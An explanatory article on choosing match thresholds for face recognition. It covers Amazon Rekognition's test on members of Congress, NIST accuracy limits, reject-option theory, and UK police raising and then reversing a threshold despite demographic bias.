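Twenty-eight false matches among 535 members is an FPIR of 5.2%. By the gallery formula, that FPIR with 25,000 faces corresponds to an FMR of about one in 465,000, which would be excellent for checking one person against one identity card. If the ACLU had compared each member with a single arrest photograph instead of 25,000, it would almost certainly have found no false matches.

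Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of color, who made up only 20% of Congress. Roughly one in ten of those members was falsely matched, compared with one in 25 of the others. The counts are small, but the difference is in the same direction as the larger differences that NIST later measured between demographic groups.

Amazon blamed the threshold, and a spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that Amazon advised police customers to use at least 95%. The next day, Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at AWS, recommended 99%. *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018) calls 80% a good default for many general uses but the wrong setting for public safety.

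According to GeekWire, Wood also said that Amazon had rerun the test against 850,000 faces at a threshold of 99 and found no false matches. At the FMR implied by the ACLU's test, a gallery of that size, 34 times the size of the ACLU's, would have produced false matches for about 450 of the 535 members. Six months later, AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* described a similar test that compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million images from a research dataset called MegaFace and also found no false matches at 99.

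These results are good evidence that a higher threshold would have prevented most or all of the ACLU's false matches. They do not show that the FPIR at 99 is zero, since a true rate as high as one in 180 could still produce no false matches in 535 searches. Amazon also did not report how many enrolled people the service missed at 99. Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, told GCN that false negatives increase between 95 and 99, and that a wanted person could exploit this by slightly changing their appearance. In AWS's sample of identity photographs, a threshold of 99 rejected almost half of the genuine pairs.

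The ACLU's main objection was that customers do not necessarily change the vendor's default threshold. Snow told BuzzFeed News that Amazon did not ask customers what they were using Rekognition for, gave them all the same default, and was recommending on its website a threshold of 80 for recognising human faces. Amazon's advice had also changed repeatedly. In 2017, Amazon and a police customer published instructions for searching arrest photographs with a threshold of 85, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*.

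Both sides had a point. Grother told GCN that he doubted anyone, including Amazon, would claim the ACLU had used an appropriate threshold. But the ACLU was testing the default settings, and Amazon knew far more than any new customer about what a score of 80 meant. The test could not show how many customers kept the default. The clearest evidence that Amazon's advice was not followed comes from *About-Face*, in which the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, describes a police customer whose system showed the five best candidates however low they scored.

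Wood called it reasonable for the government to specify the confidence levels that police must meet, which would take that decision away from customers. AWS still quotes the passage.

### Amazon's present advice

Amazon now bans police from using Rekognition's face comparison and search in criminal investigations, so its current thresholds are for other customers. In an October 2024 document on responsible use, AWS gives 95 as an example threshold for identity checks and 80 for finding people in films and photo albums. People have an incentive to cheat an identity check, and the photographs are usually alike, so a strict threshold rejects few genuine matches. Family photographs vary much more, and few people try to fool the software that sorts them.

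But elsewhere AWS recommends a threshold of 99 when highly accurate matches are important, and it uses the same figure for a system that checks employees' faces along with their badges. A customer building such a system could reasonably choose either 95 or 99 on Amazon's advice. If the customer doesn't set a threshold, the default is 80.

The best public evidence for a threshold of 95 is the iBeta test described earlier, which used clean, well-lit photographs of six groups divided by skin tone and gender. In the worst group for each measure, Rekognition accepted about one stranger in 830,000 and rejected about one genuine pair in 3,550.

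These error rates are very low for comparing one person with one document, but less impressive for searches. If every comparison had the worst group's FMR, a search of 25,000 people would return a stranger about 3% of the time, and a search of 850,000 about 64% of the time. At that rate, a threshold of 95 would keep false positives to one search in 1,000 only for galleries of up to about 830 people.

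### NIST's tests and limits

Unlike an individual customer, NIST compares hundreds of algorithms whose scores use different scales. It therefore sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same false positive rate, then compares how often the algorithms miss genuine matches.

For verification, the default FMR is one in a million, according to Biometric Update. At that setting, an algorithm from the company Iris ID rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs, which ranked it 112th among more than 350. For identification, NIST has set thresholds that limit the FPIR to 0.3%, as Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* explains. NIST's separate investigation test uses no threshold and checks whether the right person appears on a list of candidates. In a study of demographic differences, NIST set thresholds that gave FPIRs of 0.3%, 3% and 30% for white men, so it could see how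 far other groups' rates differed.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* reports that, from November 30, 2026, developers must submit a sufficiently accurate verification algorithm before entering NIST's identification tests for the first time. The algorithm must have an FNMR of 2.5% or less at an FMR of one in a million on NIST's Visa-Border dataset. Developers already had to demonstrate high accuracy in verification, as NIST (2019) noted, but there was no published figure. About three in ten of the algorithms with a result on this test do not meet the new standard, though a developer needs only one that does.

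An algorithm that meets the standard may not be ready for large searches. In one of Grother's examples, the gallery holds 12 million people. If comparisons were independent, an FMR of one in a million would produce a false match in practically every search. Keeping the FPIR to 0.3% would require an FMR of about one in four billion. The entry test does not measure how many genuine matches an algorithm still finds at that threshold.

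The limits in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) are looser and apply to working systems. One volume covers enrolment, when a service first establishes who someone is, and a companion volume covers later log-ins.

| Task | Limit on false positives | Limit on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment, comparing a person with their document | FMR of 1 in 10,000 | FNMR of 1 in 100 |
| Enrolment, searching for an existing record | FPIR of 1 in 1,000 | None |
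| Log-in | FMR of 1 in 10,000 in every demographic group | FNMR below 5% (recommended) |

Azure's default threshold of 0.5 is designed for a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100,000, a tenth of the log-in rule's limit. A group with 20 times the designed rate would exceed that limit.

Under the enrolment rule, results for any group may be no more than 25% worse than for the whole population, so if the overall FMR is one in 10,000, no group may exceed 1.25 in 10,000. A system with an overall FMR of one in a million and a rate of five in a million for its worst group would easily pass the log-in rule but fail the enrolment rule. Raising the threshold would reduce both rates, but not necessarily the ratio between them. Given the differences that NIST has measured between groups, this may be the hardest limit to meet. Amazon's published iBeta figures do not show whether Rekognition meets it, because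 they give the worst group's rates but not the overall ones.

For searches, NIST requires a test gallery at least 90% as large as the one in use, which is sensible because the FPIR grows with the gallery. If a search suggests that an applicant is already enrolled under another name, the service must have a person check the result before turning the applicant away, since the match might be a twin.

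Vendors can have the Kantara Initiative, an outside body, certify that their identity services follow these guidelines. Kantara published criteria for the latest version in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

NIST acknowledges that the FMR does not account for active impersonation, and that anyone can photograph a face or find a photo of one online. Partly for these reasons, it does not allow login by face match alone, however high the threshold. The user must also have a physical device, such as a registered phone or security key, and the service must always offer a way to log in without biometrics.

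## When a service should decline to answer

The bank in the earlier example paid $2 for every genuine customer it rejected, and chose the threshold with the lowest total cost. An owner can make the same comparison for a single log-in or search, and the service should answer only if the expected cost of a wrong answer is lower than the cost of declining. This principle is known as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who set out the theory in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

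### Chow's rule

If a correct answer costs nothing, the service should answer when:

(1 − p) × c_E < c_D

Here p is the probability that the best candidate is the right person, c_E is the cost of a wrong answer and c_D is the cost of declining. Suppose a wrong name at a staff entrance costs $500, and a refusal costs $5 because a guard has to check a badge. The door should open only if the chance of error is below 5/500, so p must exceed 99%. In a family photo album, a wrong tag might cost the owner one cent of effort and a missing tag two cents. Declining then costs more than an error, so the software should always guess.

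Errors often differ in cost. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general form, in which the expected cost of returning the name h for a picture x is:

r(x) = Σ p(y | x) × ℓ(y, h)

The sum runs over every person y the picture might show, and ℓ(y, h) is the cost of answering h when the truth is y. Suppose the top candidate at the staff entrance has a 97% chance of being right. There is a 2.5% chance that the visitor is a different employee, which costs $20 to sort out, and a 0.5% chance that the visitor is an intruder, which costs $500. The expected cost of accepting the top candidate is $0.50 + $2.50 = $3, so the door should open. If both kinds of error cost $500, the expected cost would be $15 and the service should decline.

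Both calculations need probabilities, and a match score is not a probability. *Classification Reliability and Reject Option*, lecture slides from the University of Naples, lists good probability estimates among the restrictive assumptions of Chow's rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimates contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which improved results on remote-sensing images. In face recognition each enrolled person is a class, so the equivalent would be one threshold per person.

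### Coverage and selective risk

Many service owners cannot quantify the harm of a refusal, so researchers describe an abstention policy by two rates. Coverage is the share of queries that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

Suppose a service handles 1,000 searches, 600 of them for enrolled people. If it always returns its top candidate, it names 570 of the enrolled people correctly and 30 wrongly. It also names the other 400 people wrongly, because they are not enrolled. The table compares this policy with two thresholds.

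| Policy | Answers | Right | Wrong | Enrolled people without a correct name | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 570 | 430 | 30 | 100% | 43% |
| Moderate threshold | 545 | 525 | 20 | 75 | 54.5% | 3.7% |
| Strict threshold | 485 | 480 | 5 | 120 | 48.5% | 1.0% |

Compared with answering everything, the strict threshold avoids 425 wrong names and loses 90 right ones. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area beneath it, which is the average risk if coverage is picked at random. Operators don't pick coverage at random, so the area is more useful for comparing methods than for choosing a threshold.

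Selective risk is an average, so it can stay low even when many of the added answers are wrong. Moving from the strict threshold to the moderate one adds 60 answers, of which 15 (25%) are wrong, yet the overall risk is still only 3.7%. As a group, the added answers are better than refusals only if a wrong name does less than four times as much harm as a refusal.

Chow's rule starts from a penalty for declining to answer. An owner could instead cap the selective risk and ask for the highest coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest risk. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which answers every search below some level of risk and declines every search above it. If a service answered a search with a 10% chance of error and declined one with a 2% chance, swapping the two decisions would lower the risk without changing coverage.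 If many searches fall exactly at the cut-off, the service may have to answer a random share of them to meet its target.

A service can decide when to decline without knowing exact probabilities, as long as it has a score that ranks searches correctly by risk. A match score works if a higher score always means a safer answer. But a score of 80 may carry a very different risk for a blurred photograph than for a sharp one, and a service with a single threshold would accept both or reject both.

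Selective risk also depends on the share of searches that are for enrolled people. Suppose that four of the five wrong names at the strict threshold went to people who were not enrolled. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then 4 in 400, or 1%, and the false negative identification rate (FNIR) is 120 in 600, or 20%. If only 10 of the 1,000 searches were for enrolled people, the same software at the same threshold would return about eight right names and ten wrong ones, raising selective risk from 1% to more than 50%.

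### People who are not in the gallery

Chow assumed that every picture belongs to one of the known classes, so a system of that kind declines because it cannot decide between known people, such as two brothers who are both enrolled. In a face search, the person in the picture may also not be in the gallery at all. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, warn against confusing the two situations. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (2026) defines closed-set identification as always picking the highest-scoring identity, and open-set identification as assigning an identity only if the score meets an acceptance criterion.

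The closed-set assumption, that every photograph shows someone in the gallery, is dangerous because it can produce a confident match for a stranger. Suppose the gallery contains only Ann and Ben, and a stranger's photograph looks 10 times more likely to show Ann than Ben. Under the closed-set assumption, Ann's probability is 10/11, or 91%. Now suppose the photograph is also 1,000 times more likely to show someone outside the gallery than to show Ben. Ann's probability falls to 10/1,011, or about 1%. The correct calculation requires an estimate of how often strangers appear and what they look like, but no developer can collect photographs of every future stranger.

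Günther and colleagues tested whether a simple threshold could solve this problem. They enrolled 602 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs, using three pictures of each. They also used two groups of people who were not enrolled. The 1,070 "known unknowns" appeared in the training data, like airport staff who walk past a watch-list camera every day. The 4,096 "unknown unknowns" appeared only in the test, like passengers.

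When every probe showed an enrolled person, thresholds were irrelevant and the best methods ranked the right person first about 96% of the time. When strangers were added, cosine similarity with a threshold performed much worse, especially at low false alarm rates. Linear discriminant analysis, which learns from labelled training faces how to separate people, rejected the known unknowns well but did far worse on the unknown unknowns.

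The method that coped with both groups was the extreme value machine, which judges a score by how crowded the area around each enrolled face is. For every enrolled photograph, it measures the distances to other people's training photographs, where distance is 1 minus the cosine. It then fits a curve to the shortest ones, scaled down slightly. The resulting probability that a probe at distance d belongs to the enrolled person is:

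Ψ = exp(−(d/λ)^κ)

The fitted values λ and κ differ from photograph to photograph, and λ is smaller where other people's faces are close. For a probe with a cosine of 0.7 (d = 0.3) and κ = 4, the probability is 0.88 for an enrolled person with few lookalikes (λ = 0.5) and 0.37 for someone with many (λ = 0.3). A cut-off of 0.5 would accept the first match and reject the second, although the cosines are identical.

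Even this method correctly identified only about 60% of enrolled people when it falsely named 1% of strangers. Günther and colleagues describe an airport camera that checks 100 people a minute against a list of criminals. At those rates, it would raise one false alarm a minute and miss 40% of the criminals. If one passenger in 10,000 were on the list, more than 99% of the alarms would be false.

Günther and colleagues ran a small test on a network that is now old. They chose the machine's settings on the same photographs they used to score it, though other settings made little difference. Their results are less useful for judging how well today's software performs than for showing that open-set search is harder than it looks.

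With real cameras, a service must also decline to name patches of background that its face detector mistakes for faces. Günther, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge*, tested systems on photographs of students walking on a campus 100 to 150 metres from the camera. The systems had to reject both these false detections and people who were not enrolled. With 1,000 false identifications allowed, the best entry correctly named 2,892 of the 12,636 faces of enrolled students, or 23%. With 10,000 allowed, the best entry correctly named 82%, but about half of all the names it gave were wrong.

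### Agreement instead of a threshold

More recent research uses evidence other than the score to detect false top matches. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) uses the ranks of the top candidate's other enrolled photographs. These should also rank high if the match is correct, but may be scattered far down the list if the candidate is only a lookalike. A classifier trained on these ranks predicts whether the person in the submitted photograph is enrolled, with similar accuracy across demographic groups. The method needs at least two enrolled photographs per person and works only with face recognition models trained by newer methods.

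In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) run the same search on ten separately trained face matchers, without the extra photographs or a threshold. If all ten rank the same person first, the system treats the probe as enrolled and returns that name. Otherwise it declines to answer. The idea is that an enrolled person's own photograph should come first in every matcher, while different matchers will tend to pick different lookalikes for a stranger.

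They tested the rule on police photographs in 36 combinations of gallery and image quality. The nine galleries held between 2,500 and 12,926 people, with one to four photographs per person. The probes were original pictures, pictures moderately degraded by blurring or by shrinking the face to 18 by 18 pixels, or pictures severely degraded to 14 by 14 pixels, with about five pixels between the eyes.

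They compared the rule with two thresholds. One was fixed at 0.495, the value that balanced the two kinds of error on original pictures. The other was retuned to balance them in every combination, which no real operator could do because it requires knowing which probes show enrolled people. The table gives the range of results across the nine galleries.

| Image quality | Result | Fixed threshold | Retuned threshold | Ten matchers agree |
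|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Enrolled people accepted | 99–100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Strangers rejected | 100% | 100% | 92–94% |
| Moderately degraded | Enrolled people accepted | 23–45% | 87–95% | 78–93% |
| | Strangers rejected | 100% | 86–95% | 96–98% |
| Severely degraded | Enrolled people accepted | 0.6–1.7% | 63–72% | 28–46% |
| | Strangers rejected | 100% | 62–72% | 97–98% |

On the original pictures, the fixed threshold made almost no mistakes, so the 2017 conclusion against simple thresholds no longer holds for sharp photographs and small galleries. Accepting a match when the matchers agreed worked worse on these pictures. It let in 6% to 8% of strangers, because all ten matchers sometimes chose the same lookalike.

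On degraded images, the fixed threshold rejected most enrolled people, and at the most severe level it accepted fewer than 2% of them. Poor images lower everyone's scores, and the best threshold fell from about 0.5 on the originals to about 0.3 on the worst images. Agreement needed no adjustment, and its accuracy, counting enrolled people and strangers equally, stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the retuned threshold's in all 27 degraded combinations.

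The two methods reach that accuracy with different errors. If the results at the most severe level for the gallery of 12,500 people with two photographs each held for the 1,000 invented searches, the fixed threshold would answer about five. The retuned threshold would answer about 520, but 200 or more of those answers would be wrong. It would accept 138 strangers and give some enrolled people the wrong name, since only 66% to 84% of the enrolled people it accepted across the nine galleries got the right one. Agreement would answer about 206 and get at most 12 wrong, because at least 97% of the enrolled people it accepted got the right name. However, about 400 of the 600 enrolled people would get no name.

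Agreement is therefore attractive where a wrong name would do serious harm, but a stricter threshold might do as well. Pangelinan and colleagues tuned their thresholds to balance the two errors, while agreement rejects far more strangers than enrolled people at the most severe level. A threshold strict enough to let through only 2% of strangers would miss more enrolled people than the balanced one, and the published figures do not show whether it would miss more than agreement does.

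The fixed threshold's result is also more reasonable than it looks, because declining to name a face 14 pixels wide is often the right decision. Under Chow's rule, it would be right if false accusations were harmful enough.

An operator who relies on agreement between matchers has no score threshold to set, but still has to trade off misses against false matches when choosing the number of matchers. With two matchers instead of ten, agreement accepted 52% to 69% of severely degraded enrolled probes, but rejected only 71% to 76% of strangers. Allowing the ten matchers to return two different names instead of one has a similar effect.

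All the probes and enrolled photographs showed Black men, so the study did not measure how the rule's errors vary between demographic groups. The ten matchers were versions of one model, AdaFace, trained on the same pictures from different random starting points. More varied matchers might agree less often, both on the right person and on lookalikes. The artificial degradation did not include the turned heads and shadows of real surveillance footage. A gallery of millions would contain more lookalikes on whom all ten matchers could agree.

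None of the pictures had been altered to deceive. Other researchers have trained networks to abstain on deceptively altered pictures. A good face swap would probably defeat the agreement rule, because all ten matchers should recognise the person whose face it imitates.

### What happens after a refusal

Another step usually follows a refusal. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of ordering more medical tests and passing a caller to a human representative, which often cost less than a mistake. In face recognition, the usual options are another photograph, a different proof of identity or a human reviewer, and each puts the burden on someone else.

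A retry takes the user a few seconds. At the hypothetical threshold of 80, the service rejects 2% of genuine users and accepts 0.1% of impostors. If two attempts were independent, 0.04% of genuine users would fail both, and the share of impostors who pass at least once would roughly double to 0.2%. In practice, attempts are not independent, because some causes of failure persist. A user who failed because of bad light may succeed by a window, but one whose enrolled photograph is ten years old will probably fail again. Most of the burden of retries therefore falls on the people the software recognises worst.

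A different proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, helps these users if they have the phone with them, but it also gives impostors a second way in. In the earlier example, the bank's total cost at a threshold of 80 was $4,496 for 100,000 log-ins, and the face check turned away almost 100 impostors. If one of them had also stolen the customer's phone and passed the code check, the bank would have lost another $5,000. The cost of declining in Chow's rule has to include such losses, and a stricter face threshold helps little if the fallback is easier to defeat.

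According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, customers can use a companion service, Amazon Augmented AI, to have people review either every prediction below a confidence threshold or a random sample of predictions. The threshold option concentrates effort on doubtful cases but leaves confident mistakes unreviewed, and only the random sample can reveal those.

At the strict threshold in the invented example, the service refuses to answer 515 of the 1,000 searches. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 17 hours, and 396 of them are for people who are not in the gallery.

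Reviewers also make mistakes. Grother considers software far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or short of time. People may do better than software with familiar faces, with twins and siblings, and at ruling out a match when a small feature appears in only one photograph. Review is therefore most useful for rejecting a candidate the software has returned, and less reliable for finding a match it missed.

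When a service declines to answer in a search of surveillance footage, the person in the picture usually doesn't know. If the search misses a match, the investigator loses a lead and perhaps the victim goes without an answer. A false match harms someone who took no part in the search, and Grother's slides give the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey as examples.

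### The case for always answering

Answering every search makes sense when someone can easily check the answers. NIST found in 2019 that for at least 5% of images, the software often ranks the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish from a false match. A threshold high enough to exclude the false matches would also discard these correct ones, which a person with other evidence might be able to confirm.

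Grother compares such searches to a web search, where the user expects a list of results and picks out the useful ones. A system that returns one name without review is more like the "I'm feeling lucky" button. The list approach suited the Maryland newspaper shooting well because police could have checked a wrong candidate against the man in custody. The state's database quickly returned a match, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018).

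The weakness of this approach is that the algorithm's false alarm rate for people who are not enrolled is 100%, as Grother puts it, and the human reviewer has to bring it down. In the invented example, reviewers would see candidates for all 400 people who are not in the gallery. If they wrongly accepted someone in 5% of these searches, 20 innocent people would become leads. At the strict threshold, only four such searches would reach reviewers. Their error rate on those four would probably be higher than 5%, because the candidates who pass a strict threshold are the closest lookalikes.

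Reviewers can also abstain. Grother lists "no decision" as a proper outcome of an investigation, and it is the only safe one when the photographs are too poor to compare.

Some systems decline at first but let the user search again with a lower threshold. Grother describes a process at Clearview AI in which a first search with a threshold of 45 returns nothing. The investigator may then search again at 42, which returns two leads with scores of 43.1 and 42.8 and hides a third candidate with a score of 16.26. The investigator compares each lead with the probe image and looks for other evidence. The investigator can see the weaker matches this way, and can tell they are weak because the first search returned nothing.

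A low threshold can also shorten a candidate list without emptying it. According to the trade publication ID Tech Wire, NIST's reports on individual algorithms now show how much a low threshold reduces the number of candidates for human review.

Photo search is the simplest case for a low threshold or none, because the owner of a personal collection can tolerate a few incorrect matches, as AWS notes. AWS recommends celebrity recognition for a similar job, indexing and searching image libraries, and the service's low minimum score for reporting a match suits that work. If a newsroom used the same service to check who appears in a suspicious video, errors would be much more serious, and the newsroom would have to discard low-scoring names itself.

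## What happened when police forces changed the threshold

In 2024, police chiefs in England and Wales raised the threshold of a national face search system because it made more errors for some groups than for others. They lowered it again within weeks, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. This is the best-documented case of a customer changing a threshold, and it involved ordinary photographs from investigations.

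### A higher threshold and its reversal

The Police National Database (PND) contains about 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people police have detained. Officers search it after a crime, using stills from CCTV, phones, dashcams or social media. British police call this retrospective facial recognition and run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software. The software, made by the German company Cognitec, lists the custody images that score above the threshold. A trained operator compares these images with the still by eye, and an investigator then checks any match the operator accepts.

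The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The ministry received initial findings between March and October 2024, according to its written answer to Parliament, *Biometrics* (2025). The software was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the probe showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under.

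The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using the council's own documents, that the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 to 3,500. The council concluded that the change had greatly reduced bias by race, age and gender but had harmed "operational effectiveness". It reversed the decision the following month.

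The published dates differ slightly. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. According to the police inspectorate's later account, summarised in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the council told chief constables about the change in November and lowered the setting later that month. The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists the current threshold.

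### How many of the lost matches were right

Coverage, the share of searches that returned a possible match, fell from 56% to 14%. These two figures don't measure how many of the lost matches were correct, because a search counts as returning a possible match whether the list includes the right person or only lookalikes. The table gives two invented sets of results for 1,000 searches that both fit the published percentages.

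| Searches, out of 1,000 | Mostly lookalikes lost | Mostly right people lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, right person listed | 150 | 450 |
| Lower threshold, only lookalikes listed | 410 | 110 |
| Higher threshold, right person listed | 135 | 135 |
| Higher threshold, only lookalikes listed | 5 | 5 |
| Right people lost | 15 | 315 |

In the first case, with the higher threshold, the police would have lost about 375 correct leads a month and avoided more than 10,000 useless lists. In the second, they would have lost almost 7,900 correct leads.

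The inspectorate found that false positives and successful matches both fell, so the police lost some correct leads, though nobody has published a count. It also found that forces often lacked the records to judge how well they were using the technology.

Scottish figures add to the uncertainty. According to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*, only 2% of Police Scotland's 4,006 searches in 2023–24 returned a potential match. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* (2025) shows that 95% of those searches used the same national database. Poor photographs may explain part of the gap between 2% and 56%, but the gap is so wide that the two figures probably count different things. The Scottish figure may include only candidates that an operator accepted.

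### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives error rates for the Cognitec software at five thresholds. The testers photographed 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and added about 180,000 custody images to make up the gallery. They ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

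With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It had difficulty recognising when the right person was absent, as the rates for searches with a threshold show.

| Threshold | Enrolled people missed (FNIR) | Searches for strangers that return someone (FPIR) | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
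| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Home Office says that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. The police setting is therefore probably in the range where the differences between groups are large.

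At 0.80, the FPIR was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Wilding and Boffey report that Black women got false positives almost 100 times as often as white women at some settings. That ratio is imprecise because the 0.1% rate for white women amounts to about one search. At 0.70 the ratio drops to about five, but the gap in percentage points is much larger, with false candidates in 72% of searches for Black women and 15% for white women.

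Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false positives but produced a different inequality. The software then missed 13.1% of Black people, 8.7% of white people and 2.1% of Asian people.

The mix of people police search for also affects who gets wrongly listed. The laboratory estimated that if the probes had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as arrests, white men would make up 29% of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70, although they account for 69% of arrests. Black women would make up 9%, although they account for 1% of arrests.

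These rates cannot be applied directly to the real database, which has about 100 times as many images as the test gallery. If comparisons were independent, an FPIR of 2.7% would rise to about 94%, and almost every search would return someone. But 44% of police searches returned nothing at the lower threshold, most likely because CCTV stills score lower than the test photographs, which were mostly sharp and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. If so, a higher threshold would have missed more correct matches than the laboratory results suggest.

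The software is also old. Cognitec released this version in 2020 and has since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. In the laboratory's test, the Idemia algorithm found everyone who was enrolled and returned no strangers, for every group, at thresholds from 3052 to 3981, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. If it does as well on CCTV stills, the police will be able to get results that are both fair and useful.

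### The 2026 inspection

In November 2025, the Home Secretary commissioned an inspection of retrospective searches. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in spring 2026 and published its report that November. The announcement of the report, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, describes the technology as a valuable and proportionate tool when police use it appropriately. But the inspectors found that safeguards were inconsistent and that some investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match.

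The police defend a low threshold by pointing to the human checks that follow it, so failures in those checks bear directly on the choice of threshold. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but Biometric Update reports that about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. Only two had audited the correct number, another 10 had audited more, and 22 had sent in incomplete figures or none.

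The inspectors could not be certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Because the records were so poor, this is only weak evidence that it had not. The inspectors made 16 recommendations, including that the police chiefs' council specify what information forces must record about their searches by the end of 2027. Those records could show how many correct leads forces lose when they raise the threshold.

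### Live cameras

Live face recognition compares the face of everyone who passes a camera in a public place with a watchlist, a small gallery of wanted people. Officers may stop anyone who triggers an alert, so a false match harms the passer-by. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, says police detained him for 30 minutes after a false match while he proved his identity.

London's Metropolitan Police raised its live threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024, and South Wales Police also uses 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Both forces use software from NEC. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the software and found no statistically significant bias at 0.6 or higher, PoliticsHome reports.

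Essex Police used a threshold of 0.55 with software from another vendor, Corsight. Each vendor has its own scale, so the lower number does not mean that Essex wrongly matched more people. Essex later paused its cameras because academics had found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities, Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

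In laboratory testing, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for live use was about one in 5,700, while police guidance is to keep false alerts to about one in 1,000 people. If 100,000 people who are not on the watchlist walked past a camera, the laboratory rate would produce about 18 false alerts and the guidance rate about 100.

POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's street cameras were correct, a selective risk of about 0.5%. This figure leaves out wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, because police have no way to count them on an ordinary street.

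The effect of a threshold is hardest to judge when a deployment produces no alerts. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a government data release, covers three days at the Welsh ferry port of Holyhead. A camera with its threshold set to 0.64 compared 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942 people and raised no alerts. At a rate of one false alert per 5,700 people, the most likely number of false alerts was zero, so the result reveals little about the threshold. It is also unclear whether anyone on the watchlist was there.

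### A sheriff's office with no threshold

The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon used Amazon's Rekognition to search its booking photographs. It was the police customer behind the 2017 instructions that recommended a threshold of 85. In January 2019, it told the news site Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a threshold. By then, Amazon had recommended 99 for police work in response to the ACLU's test on members of Congress.

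The office's system always listed the five best candidates, so investigators could at least see that they were choosing from a list. A British officer whose search returns one candidate above a secret threshold may more easily assume that the software has identified the person.

### The case for more leads and the case against

Police argue that a low threshold is justified because a trained person can discard a false lead, whereas a missed match may leave a violent offender free. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) credits retrospective searches with 127 arrests after the summer 2024 riots. It also reports 962 arrests from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in the year to September 2025. The inspectorate urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

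These figures are good evidence that face recognition helps police find people, but weaker evidence for using a low threshold. The 962 arrests came from live cameras, which use different software from the database. Nobody has published how many of the 127 arrests would not have been made at the higher setting.

Critics reply that the leads come at the expense of innocent people. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that police are still using "biased settings" and searching millions of unlawfully held custody images. The APCC (2025), the association of the elected officials who oversee the police, complained that forces had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

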